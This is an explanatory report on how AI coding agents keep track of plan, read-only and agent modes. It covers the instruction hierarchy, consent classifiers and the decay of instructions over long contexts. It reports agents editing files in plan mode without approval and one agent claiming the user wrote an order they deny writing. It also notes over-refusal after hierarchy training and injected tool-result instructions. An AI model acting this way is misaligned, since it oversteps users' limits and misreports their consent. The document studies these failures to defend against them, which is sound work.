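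Unlike a transformer, the LSTM has a stored value that it can overwrite. The best remedies Liu and colleagues tried cut the transformer's errors about tenfold but never eliminated them. Language models with around 10 billion parameters also made rare errors when the task was put in ordinary words, and the errors were more common on longer sequences. These models are old and small, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail.

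Naming the new mode at every switch makes the problem easier. If the harness wrote only "mode toggled", the model would have to work out whether the number of toggles was odd or even, and missing one would give the wrong answer. The shuffling task that Li and colleagues used is similar but harder, because every shuffle affects the final order. They trained models on a million sequences of 100 shuffles each, mostly starting from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

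The models' activations were consistent with a method that combines neighboring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, rather than going through them one at a time. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven doublings cover 128. Some models first worked out whether the overall shuffle was odd or even, then used a similar method for the rest. Accuracy was near perfect up to about the length of the training sequences, then dropped steeply. Combining switches between named modes is trivial, since "switch to plan" followed by "switch to agent" amounts to "switch to agent". It is not known whether language models process ordinary text this way.

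Developers can also train a model to follow the latest switch. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Users can switch between them with the flags `/think` and `/no_think`. Some training conversations contained several flags inserted at random, and the responses followed the last one. The model has to track which setting is current, just as an agent has to track its operating mode, but these settings aren't operating modes because they don't restrict what an agent may do.

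Following the right flag doesn't guarantee that the behavior stops. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) measured how often reasoning text still appeared after thinking had been turned off through the model's own controls. For Qwen3 32B, the rate was 0% on yes-or-no questions, 37% on multiple-choice questions and over 99% on open-ended ones. Some explanation is natural in an open-ended answer, so not all of this is disobedience. But the effect of the same setting depended heavily on the task.

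### A session with five switches

Suppose the billing session continues for a long time and the user changes the mode five times. The table shows every message that mentions a mode.

| Message | Content | Mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness announces agent mode | Agent |
| 6 | Switch 1, to read-only | Read-only |
| 14 | Switch 2, to agent | Agent |
| 23 | Switch 3, to plan | Plan |
| 31 | Switch 4, to agent | Agent |
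| 40 | Switch 5, to read-only | Read-only |
| 44 | A tool returns project notes that recommend agent mode for invoice fixes | Read-only |

At message 45 the user asks the agent to deal with line 88. The session is in read-only mode, so the agent should describe the fix without making it.

To answer correctly, the model has to find the latest message that changed the mode, which is number 40. Several plausible shortcuts wrongly give agent mode. It is the first mode in the context, the one the harness has announced most often (three times, against two for read-only and one for plan), and the one mentioned most recently, in the project notes.

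The correct statement is present and only five messages old, so a missing or distant rule would not explain an edit here. The problem is that the older statements are still in the context and look just like the current one.

### Interference from earlier values

Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier learning disrupts the recall of something newer. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested for it in language models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. Each model read a stream of updates to 46 variables, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock", and then had to give the latest value of each. The number of updates per variable ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time that number doubled. The errors were mostly values that later updates had replaced, but at the highest numbers of updates the models increasingly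 gave values that had never appeared.

With the stream's length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost 100% accurate when tracking two of the variables but less than 5% accurate when tracking all 46, so the length of the text doesn't explain the errors. This is fairly reassuring about modes, since a session has only one mode to track and few sessions would switch it hundreds of times.

Wang and Sun also tried telling the models to forget the earlier values. With 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the errors clustered around where the instruction appeared. In another test, they first asked the models where in the text the answer would be. The models correctly said it was at the end, but were no better at retrieving it. So a model that can explain that the latest mode switch applies may still act on an earlier one.

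Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the experiment with 39 models and asked them for either the first or the latest value. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per variable to 3% with 300, while accuracy on the first value was still 25% with 300. Every model scored better overall on first values than on latest ones, which suggests that models recall the mode set at the start of a session better than later modes.

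The models' scores for retrieving the latest value varied widely. Out of a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170.3, GPT-5 scored 99.2 and OpenAI's o1 scored 22.0. Model size had no clear effect here, although larger models did better in Wang and Sun's study. Small differences between the scores are unreliable. GPT-5 and o1 have identical scores for retrieving first values, even though at 300 values GPT-5 recalled 38% of the first values and o1 recalled all of them. Newer models have replaced all three, so anyone choosing a model for an agent would need to test it directly.

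*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the interference to the design of attention, which has no way to selectively suppress out-of-date entries. Attention can give an old entry very little weight, but the entry remains available and competes with the current one. Chattaraj and Raj offer a similar explanation but acknowledge that they haven't tested it by looking inside the models.

The two studies disagree about which old values models mistakenly give when there are only a few. Wang and Sun found that the wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that they were values from early in the sequence. Both patterns would lead to the same mistake in the five-switch session, because the first mode and the one before the last switch are both agent mode. If the results for word lists carry over to modes at all, this mistake should be rare after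 only five switches.

One of Wang and Sun's remedies did help considerably. They inserted a fake exchange into the stream, in which a user asks for the current values, the assistant gives them, and the user starts a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But the break reduced the influence of everything before it, and an agent usually needs some of that material. Starting a new chat for plan mode, as Cursor advises, has the same drawback to a greater degree, because it removes everything the agent has learned about the project along with the old mode statements.

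## Who can change the mode, and how the agent can tell

In the five-switch session, the project notes in message 44 contained a recommendation to use agent mode, but the session stayed in read-only mode because project notes cannot change the mode. To find the latest switch, the agent has to tell real switches from text that only mentions modes. A switch is real only if someone entitled to change the mode does something that counts as changing it. An agent may get the first condition wrong by obeying a file without authority, or the second by taking a user's comment on a plan as permission to carry it out.

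### Who may change the mode

The operator, who deploys the agent and writes its system prompt, can decide how much say the user gets over the mode. Under the Codex plan prompt, an order typed by the user doesn't end plan mode. Other operators let the user lift a restriction in conversation. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that plays a duck with a secret. Its system prompt allows it to reveal the secret only to a user who types the exact phrase "casts speak with animals".

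An agent may also have some authority over its own mode. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for a coding agent, the agent can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, but the user leaves it by pressing a key. This asymmetry makes sense because an unnecessary restriction wastes some time, but a restriction wouldn't really restrict the agent if the agent could lift it.

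Normally, a file or web page that the agent happens to read has no authority over the mode, but users can deliberately give a file authority. Cursor loads rules from a folder in the project, and in *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, Cursor staff suggested adding a rule there that forbids edits in plan mode without explicit approval. That rule has authority because the user put it where the harness loads instructions from, while the same sentence in a log file would have none.

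### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source so that a lower-ranking instruction can't override a higher-ranking one. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) as a defense against people who try to take control of a model through the text it reads. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last.

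Wallace and colleagues wanted models to follow instructions from below the top level that are aligned, meaning they fit the goals and rules above them, but not those that are misaligned. A chatbot that sells cars should answer in Spanish if the user asks, but it shouldn't act as a gardening helper.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones. For aligned instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. The trained model resisted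 attacks much better, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the new ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i accepts, then

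Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the system message in the billing session forbids edits. If the user asks the agent to look for the same mistake in other files, the agent can follow both instructions by searching without editing. If the user asks it to change line 88, it can't follow both, so under the procedure it drops the user's instruction and leaves the file alone.

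The companies' published rules for their models also rank instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In a March 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level and asks models to prioritize the "letter and spirit" of instructions with more authority. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey developers and users except in specific categories of harmful request. OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. According to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values and adds guidance on side effects.

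Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows operators to adjust or restrict Claude's default behavior toward users, within Anthropic's policies. In its summary of the constitution, Anthropic generally puts respect for appropriate human oversight of AI ahead of helpfulness.

An operator can therefore impose a plan mode. Under OpenAI's rules, a user's restriction also binds the model unless an instruction with more authority overrides it. The "spirit" of a restriction also matters. If plan mode forbids editing files and the agent writes the repaired code into a new file, it has obeyed the rule's wording, but a user who wanted to review changes first would still object.

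### How well models follow the ranking

In early tests, models often failed to follow the system message when the user message contradicted it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". Each pair was tested with one rule in the system message and the other in the user message, and then with the two swapped, for a total of 1,200 test cases. With only one rule to follow, the six models complied 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, average compliance with the system message ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5 7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

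The models also had biases that didn't depend on which rule had priority. All six favored lowercase over capitals, for example. They rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20% of its answers, and 38% of those answers still followed the user's rule. Compliance rose considerably when Geng and colleagues labeled the two rules and stated which took priority, from 20% to 77% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Putting this statement in the user message worked at least as well for most of the models, so stating the priority mattered more than where it was stated.

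These tests used single messages and rules about format. Mu and colleagues wrote 239 more realistic test cases for 14 system prompts based on real chatbots. They also ran a stress test in which the system prompt for a game contained up to 20 if-then rules, each requiring certain text when its condition was met. Nothing in the conversation conflicted with the rules, yet the success rates of all five models fell toward zero as the number of rules grew. An instruction to leave a mode when the user says "start" is also an if-then rule, and the system prompt usually contains many others.

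Newer models do better on average, but they vary widely. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that some of their eight models favored the system message, some favored the user, and others gave an instruction the same weight wherever it appeared. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system message.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's request over instructions in tool results 69.6% of the time. Without a conflict, they passed about 97% of the tests.

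Some of these tests restricted which tools the model could call, much as an operating mode does. Models respected a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all but certain tools 70.4% of the time, and a ban on every tool 53.2% of the time. Read-only mode most resembles a ban on all but certain tools. Results varied widely between models. Across all three kinds of ban, GPT 5.4 scored 100%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 35.8%. Newer models have since replaced the first two.

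Claude Opus 4.6 also resisted every conflicting instruction in a tool result, so it was better at ignoring files than at keeping to a tool ban when a user tried to override it, perhaps because users, unlike files, often do have authority. Models upheld a system rule against direct requests to break it 78.3% of the time on average, and 93.2% of the time after McCauley and colleagues strengthened the rule's wording, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it.

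Training can also help. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that a program could grade, while a second model kept generating new ones. On separate tests, its success rate rose from 84% to 95% in conflicts between system and user, and from 83% to 95% in conflicts between developer and user. It stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer. On Mu and colleagues' handwritten cases, the success rate rose from 82% to 89%.

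### What a ranking leaves open

A supporter of ranking instructions could argue that the remaining failures only call for better training. If the harness states the mode in a system or developer message and the model ranks instructions perfectly, the model doesn't have to work out whether "good, carry on" changes the mode, because the user's words rank below the mode text. Project files rank lower still. A user who wants edits can switch modes in the menu, and the harness will state the new mode with the same authority as the old one. This argument works for Codex, because its plan prompt rules out mode changes through conversation.

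It fails wherever the user may end the mode in conversation. Suppose the system message says "no edits until the user approves the plan". In Guo and colleagues' procedure, the set of responses that the system message accepts is then

C₁ = all responses without edits, if the user has not approved the plan,

C₁ = all responses, if the user has approved it.

The procedure starts with C₁ and uses the user's message only later, but here C₁ depends on what that message means. A model that ranks perfectly still has to decide whether "good, carry on" was an approval.

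Ranking doesn't help with modes that users set in conversation either. If a user types "don't change anything yet" and later "fine, fix line 88", both messages have the same rank. The model has to infer how far the second message lifts the restriction in the first.

A role label shows how a text reached the model, but not always who wrote it. Harnesses such as OpenDev insert reminders under the user's role. Anthropic's engineers point out that when an agent delegates work, its instructions reach the helper as a user message, so every task looks fully authorized to the helper. A model that relies on labels would treat these reminders and instructions as the user's wishes.

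Most tests of the hierarchy can't detect mistakes about approval, because the user in them has no right to lift the rule. A refusal can satisfy a prohibition in *IH-Benchmark*, so a model that never left plan mode could score very well. Guo and colleagues come closer to testing for these mistakes with tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden. In one, the system message gives a password and says it isn't confidential, and a model that refuses to reveal it fails. GPT-5-Mini scored 0.79 on such tasks before training and 1.00 afterwards, but its score on a similar test from another source went from 0.91 to 0.90. Even in these tasks, the permission is already in the system message, so the model doesn't have to work out whether a user has just given it.

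### What counts as a switch

Many products tie the mode switch to a distinct user action, so the agent mostly doesn't have to guess whether the mode has changed. In Copilot CLI, according to GitHub, the user presses Shift+Tab to enter or leave plan mode. GitHub (2025) describes a "Start Implementation" button for Copilot in several code editors. According to Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode*, each further message from the user leads to a revised plan, so a message alone doesn't start the work. The mode is harder to determine when a typed message might also change it.

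A user who replies "Looks good" to a plan is praising it and may also be telling the agent to start. If the product has a button for starting, a user who wanted to start would probably have pressed it, so the agent should stay in plan mode and mention the button. If typing is the only way to approve, the meaning depends on what the agent asked. "Looks good" is an approval if the agent asked "Shall I start?" but not if it asked "Is this the right file?"

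The same goes for more forceful phrases. In *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode*, the model had suggested including some findings, and the user replied "Do it". Cursor's staff said the model took this as a signal to implement the plan instead of amending it, and described this as a known class of bugs.

A statement in a project file that planning has ended does not change the agent's mode. The statement may be accurate, so it gives the agent a reason to check whether the user has approved the plan, but the approval has to come from something the user did.

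An agent should be especially careful with files that quote the user. One Copilot CLI user asked for a translation fix, and after finishing it the agent loaded a plan it had written in an earlier session. The plan contained a note quoting the user as ordering the agent to execute the plan and not stop. The user did not recognize the quote. Cursor's staff confirmed a related bug in *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, where the agent started work and claimed that the user had written "Implement the plan as specified". The user denied writing it. Wallace and colleagues rank a model's own output below the user's messages, and that output should keep its lower rank even when it quotes the user.

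A user may also ask for an edit while the interface still shows read-only. The user may have forgotten the setting or may expect the request to override it. In either case, the agent can describe the edit, say that the session is read-only, and let the user switch modes.

If the restriction exists only in the conversation, there is no setting to change. A user who typed "don't change anything until I say so" and now types "fix line 88" has lifted the restriction, at least for line 88. But if a team lead declared a code freeze, another team member may not be entitled to lift it, no matter how clearly they ask.

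Some agents have in effect treated a user's silence as consent, though silence is a poor basis for assuming it. Cursor's staff acknowledged in 2026 that when the plan-mode prompt timed out, the agent kept working instead of waiting.

It can also be unclear how long an approval lasts. One Copilot CLI user complained that after the agent had carried out a plan, the session stayed in its implementation mode, so the next, unrelated task started without a plan. The user relied on plan mode as a safety mechanism and wanted the session to return to it after each task. The harness followed a consistent rule, but that rule extended the approval to later tasks, which this user had not intended.

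### Copilot CLI issue 1663

Issue 1663 on Copilot CLI's GitHub tracker combines several of these difficulties. The user, running version 0.0.416 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, switched to plan mode and described a new feature. The agent wrote a plan, then called the `exit_plan_mode` tool, which asks the user to decide on the plan. According to Plannotator, which makes a plug-in for reviewing these plans, approval lets Copilot continue, while feedback sends the plan back for revision.

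The user typed "Implement the new feature and configure .env file" as feedback. The agent edited two source files and two configuration files, ran tests, and marked all its tasks as done.

The sentence reads like an order to start, but the user typed it where users give feedback on a plan, and such feedback is normally a request for a better plan. The user could have wanted to add configuring the `.env` file as a step. Even if the sentence was an order, the user expected the agent to wait for a change of mode.

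The plan-mode instructions, as the user quotes them, are partly to blame. They tell the agent not to start implementing unless the user explicitly asks, and give "implement it" as an example. They then tell the agent to respond to such a request by suggesting that the user leave plan mode with Shift+Tab. An agent that gave more weight to the first instruction than to this later one could have concluded that it had permission to implement. The user maintains that nobody explicitly said "implement it", but the feedback came very close.

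The user conjectures that the feedback option may have led the agent to interpret a comment as an instruction to leave plan mode. As with issue 1543, the harness might instead have switched modes itself, or the model might have had the correct mode in its context and edited anyway. Determining which happened would require the harness's logs.

If the harness returned the feedback as the result of the tool call, which seems likely, the user's words reached the model through the lowest-ranked channel in the hierarchy. A model that strictly ignored instructions in tool results would then have ignored the user. The harness could have prevented much of the confusion by adding a sentence to the feedback, such as "The user has not approved the plan, and plan mode is still active."

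### How well a model can judge consent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rare measurement of how well a model judges whether a user has authorized something. In auto mode, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the agent's riskier actions before they take effect. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "Can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction to fix it.

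The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. Removing the user's messages as well made the classifier miss fewer dangerous actions, but also made it block actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Approving an action once also doesn't authorize similar actions later.

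The sample is small, and the classifier doesn't review switches into and out of plan mode or ordinary edits within the project, so the result doesn't give an error rate for plan approvals. But "clean up the PR" raises the same problem as "looks good", because the user has clearly agreed to something and the model has to work out what the agreement covers.

A stricter standard of consent leads to more interruptions. The classifier has two stages. The fast first stage, which leans toward blocking, missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions when used alone, but it would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. Anthropic also tried rewording the classifier's prompt to improve its judgment of consent, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

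## Why mode instructions weaken as the context grows

An agent can identify its mode correctly at the start of a session and still break that mode's rules fifty messages later, even though the mode hasn't changed and its instructions are still in the context. Cursor's staff implied this when they advised users to start a new chat for plan mode. Researchers have measured the effect mainly in chatbots, with rules about style and format, and they disagree about how common it is and what causes it.

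### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user, and the other was the chatbot under test. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and paired each with a test question and a short program that scored the reply from 0 to 1.

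To test how well the chatbot was following its prompt in, say, round five, they took the conversation up to that point, replaced the user's latest message with the test question, and had the chatbot answer. For the French prompt, the question was what a tourist should do in London. The test question never became part of the conversation, so it could not affect later rounds.

Over eight rounds of talking with another copy of itself, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less, on average across 200 conversations. It also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are now very old.

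### How a model shares out its attention

Li and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. A transformer has many attention heads, small components that work in parallel at each layer. When the model produces a token, each head gives a weight to every token in the context, and the weights add up to 1. The head then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Because the total is fixed, any weight given to new tokens leaves less for the system prompt.

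Attention heads don't spread their weight evenly across the context. They can give a large weight to a single distant token, so a long context doesn't automatically make an early instruction ineffective. If a head did spread its weight evenly, a 100-token mode instruction would receive 10% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 100,000.

The system prompt's share of a head's attention is

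π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n),

where n is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α(t,i) is the weight that token i receives when the context is t tokens long. Li and colleagues tracked this share in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. It stayed roughly constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. With an even spread, it would have declined smoothly with every token.

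One explanation for this weakening comes from a simplified mathematical model. In it, text that the language model generates stays close to what the context already contains, while messages from someone else add new material that draws attention away from the prompt. Tool results in an agent session would presumably have the same effect, since the language model doesn't write them either.

These measurements show only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it fell together. The attention data also came from a smaller model than the drift data did.

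### Raising the system prompt's share

To test the connection, Li and colleagues changed the attention weights directly, using a method they call split-softmax. It replaces each weight α with a new weight α′:

α′ = α × πᵏ / π for tokens in the system prompt,

α′ = α × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π) for all other tokens.

The number k lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values make the correction stronger. The weights still add up to 1, but the system prompt's share rises from π to πᵏ. For example, if k is 0.5, a share of 4% rises to 20%, and each token outside the system prompt loses a sixth of its weight.

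Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its system prompt better in 16-turn conversations, but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, it worked at least as well overall as two alternatives: repeating the system prompt before user messages, and running the model with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. Repetition worked less well than split-softmax early in the conversation but better in later turns.

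This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because changing the attention changed the behavior. But extra attention to the prompt might counteract drift whatever its source, so the result doesn't prove that falling attention caused the drift. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a harness that calls a commercial model through an API can't use it.

### Eight rules over 25 turns

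In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested agents that had tools and compared prohibitions with requirements to do something. Gamage reports 4,416 trials across 12 models, but the numbers listed for the individual models add up to 4,776.

In each trial, an agent investigated why a web application's connection to its cache had timed out, using tools that returned invented data. At turn 2, the user told it to read a file of eight rules and acknowledge them. The user then made some specific requests, followed by generic messages asking the agent to continue. Finally, at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

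Gamage ran the trials in three arms. In the control arm, the agent had only its three basic tools. In the second, the harness added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, for the last few turns. The third used 20 descriptions of similar length but more neutral content, to separate the effect of length from that of content. Gamage ran this arm on only two models. Most combinations of model, arm and depth had 30 trials.

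Results for each rule exist for only four of the models. For the other eight, Gamage recorded only whether an answer broke at least one rule. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 obeyed each rule in the control arm.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
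| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |

At turn 25, every answer included the incident number, yet four out of five contained forbidden bullet points.

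Gamage also calculates a "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance falls to 50%, by drawing a straight line between neighboring measurements. With the cloud tools added, Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 16 of 30 trials at turn 10 (53%) and in 11 of 30 at turn 13 (37%). The threshold is therefore

10 + (16/30 − 15/30) / (16/30 − 11/30) × (13 − 10) = 10 + 1/5 × 3 = 10.6.

The control arm has the same values at these two turns, so it gives the same threshold. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Calling this depth "safe" is also too generous, because half the answers there break the rule. With the cloud tools added, compliance was already down to 50% at turn 5.

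Qwen 3.5's threshold of 7.1 turns must come from the control arm, though Gamage defines the measure using the arm with added cloud tools. With those tools, Qwen 3.5 avoided bullet points in only 10% of answers at turn 5, so its compliance was already below 50% before turn 7.1.

### Prohibitions or strong habits

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as the context grows but keep following requirements. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four models with detailed results, but most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points. In Qwen 3.5's control arm, compliance with that ban fell from 60% to 10%, while compliance with the other four prohibitions never dropped below 90%. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell considerably in Mistral Large 3.

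Models also failed to follow some requirements. Qwen 3.5 included the audit tag in only 47% of its control-arm answers at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25. Nemotron 120B improved, including the incident number in 37% of answers at turn 5 and 100% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B barely declined, breaking a rule in just two of 363 trials.

The data better fit a distinction between rules that oppose a strong habit and rules that don't. A model can avoid the word "however" without changing much else. But the user asked for a long summary, and many models use bullet points in those by default. Gamage rated the incident number and the bullet-point ban as equally hard, but a model only has to mention the number once, while it has to avoid bullet points throughout the answer. Longer answers give it more chances to break the ban, and Gamage did not adjust for length.

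How the rules reached the model may also matter. The agent read them from a file, and the system prompt described only the task. Tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy, although the user had told the agent to read the file and acknowledge its rules. A mode stated in a system or developer message might therefore last longer. All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage acknowledges not testing rules such as "never reveal API keys".

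The experiment is still relevant to operating modes, because modes consist mostly of prohibitions that oppose strong habits. A coding agent that finds a bug will normally fix it. Read-only mode has to prevent that every time, and a single edit breaks it. In these respects, read-only mode is more like the ban on bullet points than the ban on "however".

If the pattern in Mistral Large 3 carries over to plan-only mode, an agent could keep producing the required plans after it had started editing files, and someone who checked only for the plan would miss the edits. A label would be no more reliable, because an agent told to begin every message with "Read-only:" might still do so in the message that reports an edit.

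### More opportunities for the same error

Long sessions can contain more mode errors even if the mode instruction never weakens. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) models the chance of completing a task with H dependent steps as rᴴ, where r is the chance of getting any one step right. By the same arithmetic, if an agent obeys its mode 99% of the time when it has a reason not to, its chance of getting through 100 such moments without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

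To show that a mode instruction weakens, an experimenter must therefore measure the error rate per opportunity, not the share of sessions with an error. Gamage did roughly this by scoring one answer per trial at different depths.

Mittal's own results suggest that long tasks can fail for reasons other than a long context. Nine older models performed tasks such as tracking several account balances. Giving them a shortened history made their success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Putting all the operations into a single prompt left the rate of decline about the same. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, but the study measured task success, not obedience to standing rules.

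### Dilution or copying

Gamage attributes the decline in compliance to attention dilution, in which the rules receive less attention as other text accumulates. This fits the findings of Li and colleagues, but Gamage could not check it because commercial APIs don't reveal attention weights. *StateGate* (2026), which proposes moving some rules out of the prompt, also assumes dilution.

In Gamage's third arm, neutral tool descriptions accounted for only 38% of the added tools' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. If only context length mattered, they should have done as much harm as the cloud-computing descriptions. Dilution could still be a cause if task-related text attracts more attention than neutral text, but context length would then be a poor guide to the risk.

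A rival explanation is that models copy their own earlier outputs. An answer that includes the incident number gives the next answer an example to follow, while one that avoids bullet points gives a much less obvious example. The first answer that uses bullet points then becomes an example of breaking the rule. On this view, each violation makes another more likely, even though the rule itself doesn't fade. Gamage concedes that the experiment cannot rule this out.

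If agents copy their earlier answers, compliance should be lower at turn 5, when they have few answers to copy, than later on. In Nemotron 120B's control arm, compliance with the three requirements ranged from 37% to 57% at turn 5 and from 87% to 100% at turn 25, roughly as expected from copying. This weakens Gamage's objection that copying would have kept compliance uniformly high from turn 5, which didn't happen in every model.

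Other experiments show that models repeat their own mistakes. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance dropped by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context, and by 24–62% after five. Across seven models, more than 75% of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions repeated an error from the context.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B could sustain a long task for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and so fewer of its own errors. That task didn't depend on anything earlier, but an agent's mode often does, so limiting the context in the same way could remove the text that sets the mode. According to a summary of related research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models are no less prone to making more errors after seeing their own, but letting a model reason before it answers removes this effect.

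If dilution is the cause, an agent is most likely to break a mode that was set long ago, such as a read-only setting from the start of a long investigation. An agent that copies its earlier actions is fairly unlikely to break that mode, because its history consists of reading files. It is most likely to fail just after a switch, when the read-only message is new but follows forty edits. Panos's report of an agent writing code in plan mode fits copying better, since the support worker blamed the long conversation before the switch.

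Both effects may occur. A test could separate them by giving an agent a long history in which every earlier answer obeys the rule. If the agent still broke the rule, its own earlier violations could not be the cause. Gamage leaves such a test to future work.

### Evidence that drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) dispute that drift keeps accumulating. They gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

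In one test, models rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points of 100 to 200 words while the user pushed for a more conversational style. In another, they played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated in both tests but didn't rise steadily in either.

For the rewriting test, the researchers fitted the change from one turn to the next with the equation

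D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise.

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, and it settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force that pulls the model back.

The negative slopes don't show that anything pulled the models back. Independent random numbers with a fixed average would also produce a slope of about −1, because an unusually high number is likely to be followed by a lower one. The slopes without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43, which fits a series with no upward trend. Eight turns are also too few to say much about long sessions.

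Drift can also stabilize at a bad level. Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell by 20 percentage points between turns 5 and 10, but by only 13 between turns 16 and 25. Compliance might eventually have leveled off with most answers still breaking the rule. Divergence from GPT-4.1 also doesn't measure how often a model breaks rules, since a model can phrase things differently from GPT-4.1 and still obey.

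### Newer models

More recent chat models follow simple rules well over short conversations. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each conversation included a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, followed by related requests that didn't repeat it. An answer passed only if it obeyed the rule and fulfilled the latest request.

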